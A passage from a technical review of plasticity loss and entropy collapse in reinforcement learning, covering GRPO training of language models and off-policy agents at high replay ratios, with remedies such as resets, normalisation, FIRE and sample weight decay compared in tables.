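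Choosing which prompts to repeat can speed up early training. *Prompt replay* (2026) favours prompts that the model answers correctly about half the time, because a group of answers to such a prompt is most likely to include both right and wrong ones. Accuracy rose faster early in training, but with aggressive reuse it levelled off sooner, and ordinary training eventually caught up.

### Low entropy is different from lost plasticity

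A model whose entropy has collapsed and a model that has lost plasticity may both stop improving, but for different reasons. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 99% and answer B 1%, and only B is correct. If it writes eight answers, there is a 92% chance that all are A, and GRPO then provides no signal. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the average gradient on B's output score is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. Supervised training on B gives a gradient of 0.99. The model may therefore be able to learn B easily but almost never generate it during training, whereas a network that had lost plasticity would learn B poorly even when trained on it directly.

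Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, cite a bound that makes the first problem more general:

$$\lVert\nabla V\rVert\le 2H$$

V is the expected reward and H is the policy's entropy. The gradient that reinforcement learning can provide approaches zero as entropy does. The bound does not limit what the network could learn from answers from another source.

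Low entropy is not always a problem. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters trained for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 in the first 120 steps and then stayed there, while accuracy kept improving. Of the 256 answers in each batch, the number in groups with mixed rewards fell from 184 to 144 in one run but rose from 112 to 168 in the other.

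### Too much supervised training beforehand

Repeating data before reinforcement learning begins can also do harm. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions to 5,000 coding problems for between 1 and 5.8 epochs. They then gave each version the same 400 steps of GRPO, with three random seeds. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten answers is correct.

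| Supervised epochs | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The version that looked best before reinforcement learning performed worst during it. The gap was much smaller in a larger evaluation afterwards, which used 128 answers per problem. Pass@10 was 0.597 for the version trained for one supervised epoch and 0.553 for the version trained for 5.8. All five versions scored lower in this evaluation than they had before GRPO.

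Aphale and Liu blame groups with identical rewards. If the chance of a correct answer is p, all eight answers in a group get the same reward with probability

$$p^8+(1-p)^8$$

More than half of groups would give no signal once pass@1 falls below 0.083. In one run, the most heavily trained version's pass@1 fell to 0.02 by step 200, where about 85% of groups would give no signal. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B started with a pass@1 of at least 0.35, so such groups were rare. Extra supervised epochs did not harm its later results, even though its entropy also fell by about half.

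The explanation is incomplete, because less varied answers do not by themselves make the average answer worse, so something else must have lowered pass@1. Aphale and Liu suggest that entropy collapse could be a symptom of plasticity loss, but they measured entropy, not the network's ability to fit new targets.

Their results also complicate advice from supervised training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training for many epochs on a small set of long worked solutions improved reasoning until the model had almost memorised the set. Those tests measured the model after supervised training, and a higher score then does not guarantee a larger gain from reinforcement learning.

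### Learning a second task

Petrenko and colleagues tested more directly how well a trained model can learn a new task. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition maths or AppWorld, then continued reinforcement learning from the best checkpoint on the other task. In both orders, models trained with GRPO did worse on the second task than models trained with DAPO or with REPO, which adjusts the advantages to maintain entropy. The results are averages over three seeds.

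In these experiments, the models trained with GRPO, which made two epochs over each batch, lost nearly 90% of their entropy. Those trained with RLOO, a related method that makes one update per batch, lost considerably less. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the GRPO models could no longer explore. But the second task also used reinforcement learning, so a network that could no longer fit new answers would have produced the same result. Training every checkpoint on the second task with supervised learning, using the same data and budget, would help distinguish these two explanations.

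### Resetting the reference policy

Training can also stall because the objective holds the model back. Many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model at the start of training:

$$L=L_{\text{GRPO}}-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

As the model moves further from the reference, the penalty pulls it back more strongly, until it cancels most of the changes the rewards would make. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, which returns the penalty to zero, and clears the optimizer's running averages. Unlike the resets in SAC and DQN, this doesn't change any of the model's weights.

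NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours, with four updates per batch of rollouts. Late in the first stage, training became unstable and validation scores fell. The scores improved again after a reset that replaced the reference model and cleared the optimizer state but left the other settings unchanged. This suggests that the weights could still learn, so a lasting loss of plasticity probably did not cause the decline. It is unclear which of the two changes helped more, because they were made together. Several later stages also changed the data, the rewards or the number of answers per prompt, so they are weaker evidence that resets help.

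The Skywork team saw a similar effect from the penalty. In the second stage of training, it pulled their model back towards the reference, and scores on AIME 2024 barely improved. They removed the penalty for their released models.

### Direct tests of plasticity

Interference between problems could also explain why a model loses abilities during reinforcement learning. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others. Because the model learns from its own answers, it mostly reinforces solutions to problems it could already solve. It may then be able to solve fewer problems, even if the network remains fully able to learn.

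None of these experiments on reusing answers or prompts measured plasticity by training the model on a new fixed target. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) ran such a test, but on pretraining. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell.

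Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, although larger models first became faster. The 12-million-parameter model got worse right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. Three small models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so plasticity loss does not require sudden changes of task. The share of dormant units was an unreliable sign of this loss. It did not rise in the 12-million-parameter model after the fifth cycle, although the model's plasticity kept falling.

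The number of 5-billion-token blocks T before the decline began grew with the number of parameters P:

$$T\approx 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

Extrapolating this rule to a model with 7 billion parameters gives about 9 trillion tokens. The Skywork team's 7-billion-parameter baseline generated at most about 45 billion tokens in 2,700 steps, or 0.5% of that. If the rule holds, reinforcement learning would add little to any loss of plasticity from pretraining. But the rule comes from much smaller models that learned to predict existing text, and training on a token in reinforcement learning may reduce plasticity more or less than training on one in pretraining.

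## Other remedies and where they fail

Besides resetting networks, researchers have tried keeping them trainable, reinitialising them more gently, and changing the data and targets they learn from.

### A larger critic in place of more updates

BRO, the agent from *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, is a version of SAC whose critic has roughly 5 million parameters, about seven times the usual number. Layer normalisation follows every fully connected layer, and residual connections let each block of layers add a correction to its input instead of replacing it. BRO also uses weight decay and full resets every 250,000 steps, with two extra resets at steps 15,000 and 50,000. It averages its two critics' estimates instead of taking the lower one, as SAC does. A separate policy explores by favouring actions whose value is uncertain.

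The paper compared larger critics with heavier data reuse by training BRO with five critic sizes, from 0.55 to 26.3 million parameters, and five replay ratios, from 1 to 15, on ten tasks with ten seeds each. An agent with 5 million parameters and a replay ratio of 1 outperformed one with 1 million and a ratio of 15, and ran five times faster because it made far fewer sequential updates. Performance levelled off at about 5 million parameters.

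Higher update ratios still helped these agents, and the best ones combined a large critic with many updates. The comparison therefore shows that a larger critic can be a better use of limited computing time than extra updates, not that extra updates are harmful.

Size only helps in a suitable network. On the dog tasks, the paper put three kinds of critic into otherwise identical BRO agents.

| Critic | Final return | Average Q-value | TD error |
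|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's own, with layer normalisation | 764 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Residual network with spectral normalisation | 74 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Ordinary network | 167 | 120,000 | 60 million |

The ordinary critic diverged even though the agent had BRO's resets and weight decay, so resets cannot replace normalisation on these tasks. A critic can also fail while its Q-values stay moderate. Spectral normalisation kept them moderate, but the critic could not fit its targets and returns were the lowest of all.

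The normalised network was not enough by itself either. Standard SAC reached at most about 25% of the maximum score with any of the three architectures, compared with more than 90% for BRO.

How much BRO depends on resets is less clear. It failed without them in the *SimBa* experiments, which used dog and humanoid tasks. But in BRO's own paper, a version with 26.3 million parameters did nearly as well without resets as standard BRO did with them. That test used a larger critic and a different mix of tasks, so a large enough critic may need resets less.

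A large critic also needs more memory, and the target network doubles that amount. According to the paper, larger models could be too slow for robots that must choose actions many times a second.

### Keeping the weights at a fixed size

Layer normalisation keeps activations in check but lets the weights grow, which slows learning in a normalised network. Multiplying the weights w before a normalisation layer by a constant c leaves the output f unchanged and shrinks the gradient:

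$$f(x;\,cw)=f(x;\,w),\qquad \nabla f(x;\,cw)=\frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(x;\,w)$$

If the weights double, the gradient halves. Plain gradient descent then changes the weights by only a quarter as much relative to their size. With Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient, the relative change halves. More updates make the weights grow faster, so a high replay ratio can slow the network's learning even at a constant learning rate.

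Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, studied this in CrossQ, a relative of SAC that uses batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations using their mean and spread over the minibatch. CrossQ passes the stored actions and the current policy's actions through the critic together, so that these statistics cover both. On MuJoCo, CrossQ at a replay ratio of 1 had outperformed earlier methods with ratios of up to 20.

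Raising CrossQ's update-to-data ratio from 1 to 5 made learning worse on dog-stand and hardly changed it on dog-trot. It helped on humanoid-walk, but only enough to match SAC. The critic's weights grew much faster at the higher ratio, and this is a more likely cause of the poor results than inaccurate Q-values. On dog-stand, the errors in the Q-values varied little even though the agent did not learn reliably.

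Palenicek and colleagues rescale the weights of the critic's first two layers to unit length after every update, which does not change the critic's output. They also apply weight decay to the final layer, lower the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001, and restore the target network that CrossQ had removed. On 25 tasks with ten seeds each, their agent with five updates per environment step was competitive with BRO with ten, without resets or a separate exploration policy. The comparison with BRO does not isolate the effect of rescaling the weights, and they tested no more than five updates per step to save computation.

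Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to almost the whole network. Their SimbaV2, a successor to SimBa that they also use with SAC, makes four main changes:

1. It rescales the input and the features after each block to unit length.
2. After every update, it rescales the weight vectors to unit length. Separate learned factors control the scale of each layer's output.
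3. It divides the rewards by a running measure of how large and variable returns are, which keeps the returns between −5 and 5.
4. The critic assigns probabilities to 101 possible returns in that range, and the Q-value is their average.

The last two changes rule out unlimited value divergence, because an average of numbers between −5 and 5 cannot leave that range. On seven dog and humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues gave the original SimBa network the new critic and reward scaling, but not the unit-length weights and features. Performance stopped improving beyond a replay ratio of 2, as it did for the original SimBa, so bounding the Q-values was not enough to make further updates useful.

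The sizes of the weights and gradients suggest why. In SimBa, the gradient grew relative to the weights in the early layers and shrank in the last ones, so no single learning rate suited both. In SimbaV2, these ratios stayed steady. These results fit the mechanism Lyle and colleagues describe, in which weights grow at different rates in different layers.

Results for SimbaV2 without resets improve with the replay ratio, but not without limit.

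| Benchmark | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, 7 dog and humanoid tasks (return) | 669 | 729 | 769 | 759 |
| HumanoidBench, 14 tasks (1 = success) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MyoSuite, 10 hand-control tasks (success rate) | 79% | 85% | 86% | 87% |
| MuJoCo, 5 tasks (1 = TD3) | 1.42 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.60 |

Most of SimbaV2's improvement comes by an update-to-data ratio of 2 or 4, although Lee and colleagues describe the scaling as consistent. Going from 2 to 8 quadrupled the number of updates but raised the average score over all 57 tasks by only 2%, from 0.892 to 0.911, and the confidence intervals overlap. Adding resets made SimbaV2 slightly worse, because the agent lost time recovering from them.

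Fixing the size of the weights also makes the learning-rate schedule more important. In an ordinary normalised network, the weights grow during training, which gradually reduces the effective step size. SimbaV2 lacks this effect, and its average score fell to 0.863 when Lee and colleagues kept the learning rate constant.

### Does SimBa need resets?

The original SimBa paper reports gains from higher replay ratios even without resets, but *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) states that SimBa has failed to scale beyond a replay ratio of 1 without resets.

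Much of the contradiction comes from the choice of tasks. The original paper used the seven dog and humanoid tasks from the Control Suite. Han and colleagues cite the SimbaV2 paper, where SimBa stopped improving at a ratio of 1 on five hard tasks from HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid robot suite. On the dog and humanoid tasks, it stopped improving at a ratio of 2. Han and colleagues' statement fits their own experiments, which use three HumanoidBench tasks, but it is too broad as a claim about SimBa.

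The first two papers disagree even on the same seven tasks, so differences in tasks do not fully explain the conflicting results. In one, SimBa without resets keeps improving as the replay ratio rises from 2 to 16, and in the other it levels off at 2. The replay-ratio sweep in *SimBa* used five seeds, and results vary widely between runs. In the main comparison by Lee and colleagues, SimBa averaged 706 at a ratio of 2 and 720 in its high-ratio version, with margins of error of 50 and 87 points. A modest benefit could easily look like a steady rise in one set of runs and a plateau in another.

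Without resets, SimBa seems to gain little from ratios above 2, and possibly nothing on harder tasks. Both papers found that resets help it at high ratios. SimbaV2, which is a different network, scales better than SimBa when neither is reset.

### Gentler reinitialisation

Shrink-and-perturb moves the weights only part of the way towards a new random network:

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-a)\,\theta+a\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

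BBF does this to its convolutional layers with a = 0.5. Choosing a is difficult because a small value may leave the damage in place and a large one erases useful knowledge.

Plasticity injection, which Nikishin and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids changing the agent's predictions at all. It freezes the last part of the network and adds two identical, newly initialised copies. One copy trains, while the other stays frozen and is subtracted:

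$$Q(x)=h_{\text{old}}(x)+h_{\text{new}}(x)-h_{\text{new, frozen}}(x)$$

The two copies cancel out at first, so the agent's behaviour does not change. From then on, it learns with fresh weights but has to store and compute all three parts.

FIRE looks for the nearest set of weights that has a good shape for learning. For each weight matrix W, it solves

$$\min_{\tilde W}\ \lVert W-\tilde W\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde W^\top\tilde W=I,\qquad\text{with solution}\quad \tilde W=W\,(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

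The condition makes the columns of the matrix perpendicular and of unit length, as in many good initialisations. The solution keeps the directions in which W acts but sets all its singular values to 1, so no direction dominates. Computing it exactly is slow, so FIRE divides W by its overall size and then repeats a cheap step, usually five times:

$$X\leftarrow 1.5\,X-0.5\,X X^\top X$$

For a matrix with singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, five steps give about 1.00, 0.99, 0.64 and 0.35. The ratio of the largest to the smallest falls from 20 to less than 3. The two largest values are now almost equal, but the other two are still well below them. The procedure adds less than 1% to training time.

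Han and colleagues also prove that weights that nearly satisfy this condition keep the units of a layer similarly active. The proof assumes that the layer's inputs vary equally in every direction, but in a trained network they may not.

FIRE was tested at high replay ratios on three Atari games with DQN, and on three HumanoidBench tasks with SAC and a SimBa network. Each method was applied once, halfway through training, to the same checkpoint and replay buffer, so no differences between the runs came from the first half.

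| Method | Three Atari games | Three HumanoidBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Worse than FIRE on Asterix, similar on the others | No better than FIRE |
| Shrink-and-perturb | Worse than FIRE on all three | Competitive |
| Plasticity injection | Poor | Poor |

These results favour FIRE, but they cover a single intervention on six tasks. Han and colleagues chose the Atari games because earlier work had reported severe plasticity loss in them. An agent that needs a reset every few tens of thousands of steps would be a harder test of FIRE.

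Outside reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues found a clearer reason to avoid full resets. When they continued pretraining a small language model on new text, a full reset did no better than keeping the damaged network, because the model lost too much knowledge. In image classification, a full reset caused a sharp drop in accuracy, while FIRE caused little or none. Methods that replace individual units, including ReDo, did poorly there. They relate this to earlier evidence that restoring a network's ability to fit data does little to help it generalise.

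Other methods use full resets but avoid the resulting drop in returns. A reset ensemble keeps several agents and resets them one at a time while the others keep acting. AltNet, from December 2025, uses two networks. One acts while the other learns from the stored data, and when the acting network is reset, the other takes over. Both methods have to train additional networks to avoid the drop, and both need a replay buffer.

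### Changing the targets and the data

REDQ and DroQ, two methods from 2021, made high replay ratios workable mainly by improving the targets. REDQ trains an ensemble of Q-networks, typically ten, and computes each target from the lower estimate of two networks picked at random. This limits overestimation, but every update trains the whole ensemble. DroQ saves computation by using only two networks, with dropout and layer normalisation. In tests by Nikishin and colleagues, dropout alone made SAC much worse, so the layer normalisation is probably essential.

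MAD-TD instead adds simulated outcomes of the current policy's actions to the training data. This directly aims to reduce the critic's errors on actions the agent hasn't tried. Lee and colleagues compared MAD-TD with other agents on the seven dog and humanoid tasks.

| Agent | Replay ratio | Resets | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | At most 2 | No | 136 |
| SR-SAC | 32 | Yes | 65 |
| BRO | 2 | Yes | 693 |
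| BRO | 10 | Yes | 767 |
| MAD-TD | 8 | No | 708 |
| SimBa | 2 | No | 706 |
| SimbaV2 | 2 | No | 729 |

SR-SAC used frequent resets and many updates but did no better than standard SAC. MAD-TD solved most of these tasks without resets, so better data can prevent the failure. However, SimBa reached the same average with a quarter of the updates and no model of the environment. MAD-TD's advantage may be greater for agents whose networks are less well normalised, but it depends on a model that accurately predicts the outcomes of new actions.

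Another option is to sample old transitions less often. One argument for this is that new data have less and less influence as the buffer grows. Suppose the buffer holds k equally large rounds of data, and the network already fits all of them except the newest. Only that round then contributes to the average gradient:

$$\nabla L=\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

After 1,000 rounds, the gradient is a thousandth of what it would be on the new data alone. The agent adapts slowly and may seem to have lost plasticity, although its network could still learn. The effect is weaker in practice because Adam partly compensates for small gradients, and the newest round's share of the buffer stops falling once the buffer is full.

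Sample weight decay counters the effect by giving a transition of age A the weight

$$w=\max\left(w_{\min},\ 1-\frac{A}{T}\right)$$

and sampling in proportion to it. The minimum weight keeps old data in use. With T = 100 rounds and a minimum of 0.1, the newest of 1,000 rounds makes up 0.7% of the samples instead of 0.1%.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WarpSAC*, tested this in FlashSAC, a version of SAC for large-scale robot simulation. The gains were largest in a small network with one residual block.

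| Task | Return, uniform sampling | Return, sample weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-run | 210 | 467 |
| Humanoid-walk | 627 | 924 |
| HumanoidBench hurdle | 84 | 101 |
| HumanoidBench reach | 3,019 | 3,529 |

In larger networks, the advantage of favouring recent data shrank on humanoid-walk but remained visible on the two HumanoidBench tasks. A small network cannot fit all the data well, which could explain why it benefits more from concentrating on recent data. Wu and colleagues did not vary the replay ratio, so their results provide little evidence about heavy reuse. Korniak and colleagues did vary it, and found that favouring recent data made little difference at the higher ratios they tested.

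An agent can also start with a low replay ratio and raise it once its critic is plastic enough, as in the visual control experiments described earlier. This avoids some early damage, but the agent has to measure its plasticity during training.

### When normalisation holds an agent back

Limiting the weights also limits what the critic can represent. In a network of ordinary ReLU layers, the output can change with the input no faster than

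$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W_\ell\rVert_2$$

where the factors are the largest singular values of the weight matrices. If the buffer covers few situations, this limit helps to prevent extreme estimates for unseen actions. If it covers most of them, the limit may mainly keep the critic from fitting the correct values.

Wu and colleagues examined this trade-off by running FlashSAC with and without weight normalisation, using sample weight decay in both versions. They compared ordinary simulations, which produce data slowly, with simulators that run many copies of a robot in parallel on a graphics processor. Each learning curve is an average over five runs with different random seeds.

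With scarce data, normalisation gave the best final return on three of the four representative tasks, but the agent did slightly better without it on MuJoCo's Humanoid. With abundant data, the agent without normalisation did as well or better on tasks from three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, ManiSkill, the best agent had neither normalisation nor a second critic.

Normalisation restricted small networks the most. Switching it off clearly improved how two simulated robots walked when the network had one residual block, but made less difference with two blocks. Some of the harm may therefore come from a lack of capacity, which a larger network could fix without removing normalisation.

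The design does not fully isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the two groups also use different simulators, robots and tasks. Training one robot on the same task with different numbers of parallel copies would be a cleaner test. Because the parallel agents also make few updates per environment step, their results are not evidence against strong normalisation at high replay ratios, though they are a reason not to use it everywhere.

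Han and colleagues saw a similar drawback in image classification. A method that continually pushed the weights towards FIRE's perpendicular form learned more slowly than FIRE, which imposes that form only at intervals. Constraining the weights at every update can protect the network but also interfere with learning.

Taking the lower of two Q-values has a comparable drawback. It protects SAC from overestimation but makes the critic's estimates too low when other measures already keep them from growing too large. BRO performed much better when it averaged its critics instead, and its overestimation did not increase. SimbaV2 takes the lower value only on benchmarks where an episode can end early through failure. In Wu and colleagues' parallel simulations, a single critic worked best on ManiSkill but was less consistent when a humanoid robot had to walk on rough ground. Whether an agent can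 do without taking the lower value therefore still depends on the task.

### Agents that keep no buffer

Many of these remedies, like ordinary resets, need old data that PPO does not keep. FIRE erases less, but Han and colleagues also developed and tested it assuming that past data remain available.

Juliani and Ash (2024) tested whether remedies from supervised and off-policy learning also work for on-policy agents. They trained PPO on changing tasks and found that several remedies failed, some of them doing worse than no remedy. Methods that continually pull the weights back towards a fresh initialisation were more reliable. These results are good evidence that a remedy may not transfer between types of agent. They are weaker evidence about which remedy would help PPO reuse its batches, because the loss of plasticity came from changes in the environment, not from extra epochs.

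Changing the network requires no old data. *SimBa* replaced PPO's networks and trained the agent on Craftax, an open-ended survival game, using 1,024 parallel environments and a billion steps. The agent learned to make iron tools sooner and later defeated stronger enemies. The experiment did not vary the number of epochs, so the new network may simply have been better at the task. Moalla and colleagues' feature penalty and Montenegro and colleagues' window of recent batches provide more direct evidence for PPO with many epochs.

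### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, regularised critic (BRO) | Value divergence, poor use of data | 5 million parameters at ratio 1 beat 1 million at ratio 15 | Usually needs resets; more memory |
| Batch and weight normalisation (CrossQ) | Growing weights | Ratio 5 competitive with BRO at 10, without resets | Not tested above ratio 5 |
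| Unit-length weights and features, bounded values (SimbaV2) | Growing weights, value divergence | Gains from higher ratios without resets | Little gain beyond ratio 2 or 4 on most benchmarks |
| Shrink-and-perturb | Lost plasticity | Competitive on three HumanoidBench tasks | Strength needs tuning; weaker than FIRE on Atari |
| Plasticity injection | Lost plasticity, drops in return | Leaves predictions unchanged at first | Extra parameters; poor results in the FIRE comparison |
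| FIRE | Lost plasticity | As good as a full reset or better on six tasks | One intervention per run; assumes access to past data |
| Reset ensembles, AltNet | Drops in return after resets | A trained network keeps acting | Additional networks; needs a buffer |
| REDQ, DroQ | Overestimation | Made ratios of about 20 workable | Cost of the ensemble; CrossQ later did better at ratio 1 |
| Model-generated data (MAD-TD) | Wrong values for untried actions | Stable at ratio 8 without resets | Needs an accurate model |
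| Adaptive replay ratio | Early loss of plasticity | Better than a fixed ratio when learning from images | Must measure plasticity during training |
| Sample weight decay | Weak influence of new data | Doubled the return of a small network on humanoid-run | Smaller gains in some larger networks; little evidence at high ratios |
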